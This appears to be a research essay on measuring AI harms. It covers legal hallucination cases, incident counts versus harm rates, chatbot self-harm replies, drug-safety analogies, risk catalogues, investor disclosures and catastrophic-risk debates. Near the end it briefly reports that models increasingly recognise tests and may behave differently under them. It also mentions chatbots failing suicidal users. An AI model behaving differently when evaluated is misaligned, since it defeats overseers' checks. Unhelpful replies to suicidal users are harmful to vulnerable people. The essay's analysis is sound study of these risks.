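Courts can also punish a lawyer without deciding where the false citations came from. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, the opposing side said that AI had produced the errors in a brief. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that 57 of the lawyer's 63 citations had errors and that he denied using AI. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports that the court called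 the brief "potentially AI-generated". The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

Lawyers are responsible for their citations whatever the source, so the court did not need a firmer finding about AI. The lawyer later reversed his position and acknowledged a "grave error of judgment", according to Divorce.law. An editor who recorded the case on the day of the ruling would have had much weaker evidence of AI use than one who recorded it after he reversed his position.

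Invented cases with realistic names and quotations are a strong sign of AI, since few lawyers would invent dozens of authorities that an opponent could look up. A single wrong page number is weaker evidence, because people made that mistake long before chatbots existed. A lawyer who denies using AI can also be sincere but mistaken. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal research tools invented or misstated material at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Someone who avoided ChatGPT could get a false quotation from one of these tools without realising that AI wrote it.

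Editors at the AI Incident Database express uncertainty in incident titles. They call the citations in the Kansas case "court-identified" and those in the Mississippi case "purportedly AI-related". The database's *judicial integrity* page lists a case in which briefs reportedly had the "hallmarks of hallucinations". Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess which company's model was responsible, and to reconsider a record if later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved.

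A count of the records leaves out these qualifications. A strict count would include only cases with an admission or a court's finding that AI was responsible, while a broad count would also include cases where the errors merely look like AI's. Both are useful, but a researcher can produce them only by reading every entry. Charlotin's list already has a column for the AI tool, and adding one for how the court knew that AI was involved would make both counts easy.

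## From incident counts to rates of harm

The number of incidents in an archive depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how many of those harms somebody records:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that an archive gains 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next. The table gives four possible explanations.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
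|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, more use | 200 million | 10 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more harm per use | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, more reporting | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, much more use of a safer product | 400 million | 5 | 10% | 200 |

Incident counts alone cannot show why reported incidents have increased. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) nevertheless treats the AI Incident Database's yearly counts of 149, 233 and 362 as evidence that harm is accelerating. It adds that the counts are severe underestimates, which is probably true but doesn't show whether AI is becoming more harmful per use.

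*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insuring AI agents, compares an incident index with a usage index and finds that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents. Both indices are rough. The incident index combines actual harms with misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits, and the usage index mostly measures consumer products rather than the business agents that insurers would cover.

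### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating harm and exposure separately in two periods. It starts with a precise question that has four parts, which they abbreviate as SORT. Their main example is about chatbots and self-harm:

- Subject: conversations between people in the United States and chatbots
- Opportunity: the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
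- Risk event: the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them
- Timeframe: a calendar year, in this case 2024 compared with 2025

A question about teenagers who died would need different data and could have a different answer.

The researchers then rate the evidence for each estimate by tier. Tier 1, the best, is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. Tier 2 combines several partial sources. Tier 3 is a plausible range suggested by experts. Tier 4 means the researchers give no estimate, because the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The final result is only as reliable as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates.

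Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate. The directions in which exposure and the harm rate move determine which of four trajectories applies.

| | Harm rate falls | Harm rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If either direction is too uncertain, the result is *unclassifiable*. The label "mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls.

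Rates of harm are easiest to calculate for automated vehicles. Reported crashes in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. Part of that fall may be due to a June 2025 rule change that exempted some minor crashes from reporting.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

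No source gives the number of relevant chatbot conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues made a tier 2 estimate. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed 18% were in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale the result up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. For January 2024, the number of relevant conversations is roughly

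34,000,000 × 0.0015 × 52/12 ≈ 221,000

They used OpenAI's tests of its models to estimate how many relevant conversations included an undesired reply. They assumed that chatbots gave such replies in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gives about 133,000 conversations with an undesired reply for January 2024. Adding up the months gives the yearly totals.

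| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harm: conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the trajectory is mitigating, although about 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

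To allow for errors, the researchers assigned an *uncertainty factor* of 2 to each harm estimate and 1.5 to each exposure estimate. A factor of 2 means they are 95% confident that the true figure for 2025 is between 2 million and 8 million. They then repeatedly drew random values for the four estimates and classified each result. The final probabilities were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

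The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws in which the harm rate fell. Repeating the calculation with the same inputs shows that the rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The method deliberately reduces its confidence when draws point in opposite directions. It subtracts the smaller share from the larger,

82 − 14 = 68

and treats only about 68% of the probability as classifiable. It then divides this 68% between mitigating and escalating in the ratio 82 to 14, which gives about 58% and 10%. The remaining 32% becomes unclassifiable.

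### What the databases recorded

Mengesha and colleagues also searched two incident databases for cases that fitted their question. Using a language model, they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two entries about general patterns. One covered OpenAI's statement about suicidal users, and the other chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

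The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, the remaining matches covered one person in 2024 and four people, in three cases, in 2025. Harm appears to have risen almost tenfold when measured by raw matches and fourfold when measured by the number of people left after deduplication, while the estimate from usage data rose only 1.7 times.

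For 2025, the estimate contains a million undesired replies for each person in the deduplicated OECD records:

4,000,000 ÷ 4 = 1,000,000

The OECD's records mostly describe people who died or hurt themselves and the lawsuits that followed, whereas the estimate counts replies, most of which only the user saw. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how many deaths the OECD missed. The method uses database cases as a minimum for harm, but a minimum of four has practically no effect on an estimate of 4 million.

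### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The fall in the harm rate does not depend much on the number of users or on the 0.15%. Because the researchers calculated harm as a share of exposure, an error in either figure would change both and largely cancel out. The rate depends mainly on the assumed shares of undesired replies. About 44% of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place by July, 20% in August and September, and 36% from October, so the average share for the year is

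0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

The 60% is the least certain of these numbers. OpenAI's clinician ratings give an alternative estimate of 19%. If that was the true share, the harm rate would have fallen only from 19% to about 15%, and with the same uncertainty factors, the most likely result would be unclassifiable.

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the trend is more reliable than the 60% or 33% figures, but only if the tests overstate failures to the same degree in both years. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and methods keep changing.

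Applying one company's figures to every chatbot could exaggerate the improvement. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Suppose that other chatbots handled 40% of relevant conversations in 2025 and kept giving undesired replies in 60% of them. The average for all chatbots would then be 36% in August and September and 29% from October, and the rate for the year would be

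0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 36% + 0.36 × 29% ≈ 44%

The rate would still have fallen from 60%, but the total would have risen to about 5.3 million instead of 4 million. An average can also hide a group whose risk is growing. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025, and such services are popular with teenagers.

Counting every undesired reply as a harm is a bigger problem. OpenAI's category covers any reply that does not fully comply with its guidelines, so it could include a clumsy answer as well as one that encourages suicide. The original question is only about replies that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. Even such a reply is closer to a hazard than a realised harm unless it makes somebody's situation worse. The 4 million figure therefore can't be converted into a number of injuries or deaths.

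The uncertainty factors are guesses, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, and they strongly affect the probabilities. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 instead of 2, the probabilities would be about 39% for mitigating, 49% for unclassifiable and 12% for escalating. "Unclassifiable" would become the most likely result even with the same underlying data.

Yearly totals also conceal what happened during 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, conversations with an undesired reply reached roughly 600,000 a month in July and then fell sharply. The figure for December is

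243,000,000 × 0.0015 × 52/12 × 0.08 ≈ 126,000

which is slightly below the 133,000 for January 2024, when chatbots had about a seventh as many US users. The researchers concede that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. A comparison of quarters would have shown a steep increase followed by an even steeper drop.

Some independent evidence supports the improvement at the end of 2025. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm in real conversations fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and safeguards, which is similar to the 60% reduction assumed here (from 20% to 8%). It is therefore fairly likely that ChatGPT became safer per relevant conversation in late 2025, but the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are much less certain.

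### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many large financial companies suffered data breaches because of AI-enabled cyberattacks. They used yearly reports from the telecoms company Verizon, each covering November to October. Breaches at financial firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall may simply reflect changes in who gave Verizon data, and Verizon did not know the size of about 70% of the firms.

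No source separated attacks that used AI from those that did not. The researchers assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use AI, which makes it impossible to distinguish a trend in AI-enabled attacks from a trend in cyberattacks generally. Exposure, which should be the number of attempted attacks, was even harder to estimate because attackers do not disclose their attempts and companies rarely report the ones that fail.

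The question about deepfake investment scams had similar problems. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI published no comparable figure for 2024. Most victims never complain. One estimate, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, is that only 4.8% of people who lose money to mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

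Nobody knows how many deepfake scam attempts Americans receive. About 249 million American adults are online, but that number has barely changed, so it can't be used to tell whether scammers are contacting each person more often. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts are probably rising faster than losses, but they did not consider the evidence good enough to classify the trend.

Even perfect data on attempts could give a misleading result. Suppose scammers use AI to send 10 million messages instead of 1 million, and the number of victims rises from 1,000 to 2,000. The harm per million messages falls from 1,000 victims to 200, so the trajectory is mitigating, but an average person is twice as likely to lose money. A bank testing its scam filter might want the rate per message, but a government deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention should use the rate per person.

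In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a different proxy for exposure to deepfakes. They counted the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave eight deepfake tools, and halved the weight of each star every two years. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity. Stars may reflect developers' interest in a tool, but they are a poor measure of how many people receive scam calls.

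The researchers concluded that statistical models like theirs are inadequate for determining risk. They proposed that experts use the models alongside other evidence to place each type of incident in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion and unmitigated". This is more practical than waiting for perfect data, although another panel could reach a different conclusion. The experts would also need to allow for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days in the 75 automated-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied.

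### What drug regulators do with voluntary reports

Medicine regulators have worked with voluntary reports for decades. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect, but many do not. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. If people reported 12% of side effects instead of 6%, the count would double without any change in the drug.

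The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats an unusual number of side-effect reports as a *safety signal*, a reason to investigate. Its *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* recommends dividing the number of reports by the estimated number of patients who took the drug, or by how long they took it. The agency accepts the number of prescriptions or kilograms sold as a substitute only if better data are unavailable. The result is a *reporting rate*, and the FDA warns against treating it as an *incidence rate*, the rate at which side effects actually occur.

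Publicity can greatly change a reporting rate. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of an antidepressant. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that reports of side effects averaged six a month before news coverage began and 79 a month while television stories about the switch ran in late 2018. Some patients may have felt real symptoms because they expected them, so the extra reports were not necessarily false.

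Voluntary reports can also arrive too late. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined 2,422 heart attacks reported to an international database. About 93% happened before the withdrawal but were reported only afterwards. European health records, which show who took the drug and for how long, contained a strong signal of the risk in 2000, about four years before the voluntary reports did. But the researchers knew which drug and side effect to look for, and their method did not correct for other differences between patients.

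Some signals are strong enough to be useful despite these problems. Voluntary reports suggested that fatal muscle breakdown was 16 to 86 times as common with the cholesterol drug cerivastatin as with similar drugs, according to *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments*. Differences in reporting are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The drug left the market in 2001.

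Individual cases are much harder to judge. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators attributed five deaths to the treatment without knowing who had received it. Three of the five patients had been taking a placebo. Someone who reads a chat log after a suicide could likewise attribute the death to the chatbot when it was not the cause.

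Like voluntary drug reports, AI incident databases can alert researchers to problems that need investigation. Measuring a harm rate requires data that combine exposure with outcomes, more as health records do. Chatbot companies have detailed records of exposure, including which model each user talked to and when, but they usually do not know what happened to the user afterwards. Hospitals that treat an injury may not know that the patient used a chatbot.

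## How predicted risks compare with recorded harms

In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues listed fraud as an anticipated risk of language models. By June 2026, malicious use was the largest category in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and most of it was fraud or similar manipulation. That prediction came true, but many other predicted risks barely appear in incident databases. A risk may be absent because it is unlikely, it has not happened yet, or the databases cannot record it.

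### Developers, researchers and the incident record

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers name, the risks that researchers name and the harms in the AI Incident Database.

The researchers took the developers' view from *model cards*, documents that describe a model, its uses and its limits. In July 2024, Hugging Face hosted 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not answered the template's request for information. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the 9,668 cards that described any.

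The researchers' view came from an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which listed 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The incident record was the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025.

Rao and colleagues then sorted the risks and incidents into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. People had already labelled the repository's risks. GPT-4o labelled each developer risk and each incident three times, and the researchers kept a label only if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 developer risks, the model's labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

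| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two domains, and its 40% is what remains after subtracting the researchers' other figures from 100%.

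Developers mostly wrote about problems they could see while testing a model, such as biased output or errors on long texts. These concerns are well founded, since bias and technical failures account for about half of the recorded incidents. But developers rarely considered what other people might do with their models. One developer warned in a model card that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", but the warning did not include the risk of fraud. Criminals have used such videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

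Researchers wrote far more than developers about inequality, job quality and environmental damage. These harms are also rare in the incident record, but Rao and colleagues call the researchers' attention to them "forward-looking" because they develop slowly and seldom make the news. That argument is reasonable for diffuse harms such as lost job opportunities.

### How much the gaps mean

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. Malicious use makes up 22% of incidents but 4% of the risks developers predict, which is good evidence of a blind spot. The evidence is much weaker for researchers, because malicious use makes up 17% of the risks they predict.

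Labelling could explain part of that five-point gap, because people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere (at least 3% of the total). It may therefore have made malicious use look more common among incidents than human reviewers would have. It probably also missed some cases of malicious use, and the net effect is unknown.

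A more basic problem with comparing the percentages is that a list of risks counts kinds of danger, while a database counts events. Suppose AI contributes to 99 frauds and one power cut in a year. A complete list would include each danger once, so fraud would make up 50% of the list and 99% of the incidents, even though nobody had overlooked fraud.

The developers' percentages count every copy of a risk section, so a warning about one popular model can count hundreds of times. About 96% of the sections were exact copies of others, often because someone had adapted an existing model and kept its card. The cards also come from a single website, and the comparison leaves out companies' internal documents, where a developer might discuss misuse more frankly.

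A better test would be whether researchers had described a particular kind of harm before it happened. This requires more specific predictions than most lists contain. Rao and colleagues recommend that each risk description include the situation in which the harm might occur, which would make it much easier to match with later incidents.

### Which domains the incidents fall into

The MIT tracker has newer and larger counts. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the totals for the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June 2026. The last column below shows how many of the frameworks in the 2024 version of the risk repository mentioned each domain. Those figures come from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) and from ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

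| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | 38% | 68% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | 76% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | 71% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | 44% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | 41% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% | 73% |

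The last column adds up to more than 100% because most frameworks cover several domains. It measures how widely researchers recognise a danger, not how serious they think it is. Slattery and colleagues did not record the likelihood or severity of the risks in their repository.

The largest contrast is in socioeconomic and environmental harms, which nearly three-quarters of frameworks mention but which make up only 2% of incidents. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* never listed more than three such incidents in a year. These low counts are poor evidence that the harms are small, because diffuse harms seldom appear as separate incidents.

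In other cases, harms occur before most frameworks cover the risk. Only 7% of frameworks in the 2026 version of the repository covered multi-agent risks. The Hugging Face breach, which involved hundreds of agents, followed a few months later. The average framework covers eight of the taxonomy's 24 subdomains, so a company that relies on a single framework will probably miss most of them.

### More deliberate harm, fewer simple failures

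The share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT, while the share that resulted from a lack of capability or robustness fell. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

The change was especially large in 2025. In an earlier snapshot of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the malicious actors domain accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 were in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also includes sexual deepfakes. Very few were cyberattacks. TIME reports that incidents of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving human-computer interaction, such as chatbot users' delusions, rose.

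Technical failures can become a smaller share of incidents even as their number grows. If they rise from 60 of 100 incidents to 90 of 300, their share falls from 60% to 30%.

MIT warns that its trends are only indicative because people report incidents voluntarily. The recorded rise in deliberate harm may partly reflect journalists losing interest in ordinary software errors and writing about deepfakes instead. But at least part of the rise is probably real, because good image and voice generators became cheap and widely available during this period.

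Counts by domain also give a fake celebrity advert the same weight as a death. Giudici and colleagues tried to account for severity with the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality. They applied it to the tracker's severity ratings for ten types of harm, and suggest looking more closely at the types with the most uneven distributions, which were environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm. However, a type of harm can have an uneven distribution without having a large total, and the ratings come from a language model.

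### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States also publish predictions about AI, because they must describe their main risks to investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Many of the warnings were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

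Company filings rarely mention AI incidents that have already happened. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed US companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
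| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the technology and the type of harm involved. Under these rules, a company whose chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice could count as having issued a general warning if it had warned only that chatbots might infringe copyright.

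The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found no disclosures they had missed. The middle categories are less certain, because a second reader disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases. At most seven incidents therefore had any substantial disclosure.

The four specific disclosures mostly involved money or legal trouble. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Two disclosures concerned General Motors, and in connection with one of them the company reported a $478 million restructuring of Cruise, its driverless-car company. The fourth concerned a lawsuit against Meta.

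The lack of disclosure does not show that companies broke the law. Securities rules generally require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an error that ruins one person's life may not noticeably affect the profits of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for more than half of the 307 incidents. But companies do not seem to disclose an incident just because it harmed other people. Of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla rated severe, only two led to any substantial disclosure.

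Researchers therefore cannot use securities filings to check whether an incident database is complete. The growing number of AI warnings in these filings also does not show that incidents are increasing, since a company can add a paragraph about AI simply because its competitors have.

### Present harms and possible catastrophes

Researchers disagree about how much attention society should give to dangers that have not yet caused harm. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, objected to the letter's focus on hypothetical future systems. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies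 do with it. Their examples included the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

The first argument for this position is that time and money are limited. A regulator who spends a year preparing for superintelligence cannot spend the same year auditing benefit systems. Present harms also have identifiable victims and often known remedies. For example, police can look for independent evidence before they arrest someone, and a hospital can stop using cost as a measure of illness. Talk of future catastrophe can also help companies by drawing attention from what they are doing now to what their products might become.

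Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, take future dangers much more seriously. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. People who share this view can argue that a record of past harms provides very little evidence about rare or new ones.

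A calculation shows how little. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since then AI has not caused a catastrophe that killed millions of people. If the probability of such a catastrophe were *p* each year, the probability of four years without one would be

(1 − p)⁴

If the event has an annual probability *p*, the probability of four years without it is (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.53. At 95% confidence, four years without the event therefore rule out only annual probabilities above 53%, far higher than almost anyone's estimate. Even that weak conclusion assumes that the systems of 2027 will be no more dangerous than those of 2023.

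Critics can reply that the calculation does not show that a catastrophe is likely either. Suppose a known harm kills 500 people a year and a possible catastrophe would kill 10 million. If the catastrophe's annual probability is one in 1,000, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, 20 times that of the known harm. If the probability is one in a million, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, a fiftieth as many. Nobody can tell from incident counts which probability is closer to the truth, and people might justify almost any policy by citing a danger that no amount of experience could disprove.

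This objection is strong against predictions that nobody can test, but many predictions about AI involve steps that researchers can observe before a disaster happens. For example, the Hugging Face breach makes some accounts of how developers could lose control more credible, although it was far from a catastrophe.

In survey experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not settle whether attention to catastrophic risks reduces the limited research funding and parliamentary time available for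 immediate harms.

The critics' argument about budgets is therefore stronger than their argument about public attention. But a low incident count is a bad reason to neglect a danger that would be new, or bias that patients cannot see. Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. For instance, requiring complete records of what AI agents do would help investigators trace a small fraud or notice an early sign that a developer was losing control.

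### How the International AI Safety Report grades evidence

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

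The report separates risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are less certain but could be severe. It also distinguishes between kinds of evidence.

| Risk | Evidence that Bengio and colleagues describe |
|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images | Well-documented harm, but limited systematic data on how common or severe it is |
| Cyberattacks | AI companies' analyses of real operations by criminals and groups linked to states |
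| Influence and manipulation | Experiments in which AI-generated content can be as effective as content that people write |
| Biological weapons | Tests that could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help |

These distinctions are more useful than simply dividing risks into real and speculative. Fraud is the most common kind of misuse in the MIT tracker, but the report treats its extent as uncertain. An experiment on persuasion can show what AI does under controlled conditions, but it doesn't show how many voters AI has misled.

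Tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons are hard to interpret. If a test cannot rule out that a model provides meaningful help, that does not show that the model does. A reassuring result would not be conclusive either, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are in a test. If a model behaves differently under testing, the test could miss a dangerous ability.

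Critics of the focus on future risks have a reasonable point about the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. A government that read only the 2026 report would learn little about the kind of discrimination that harmed Dutch parents. Bengio and colleagues explain that uncertainty is greatest about emerging risks and that a United Nations scientific panel will consider the broader concerns. The narrower scope could leave a gap if that panel does not cover them thoroughly.

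The biological case also shows that companies do not always wait for an incident before acting. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests had not ruled out the danger, a decision they could not have based on a count of past attacks.
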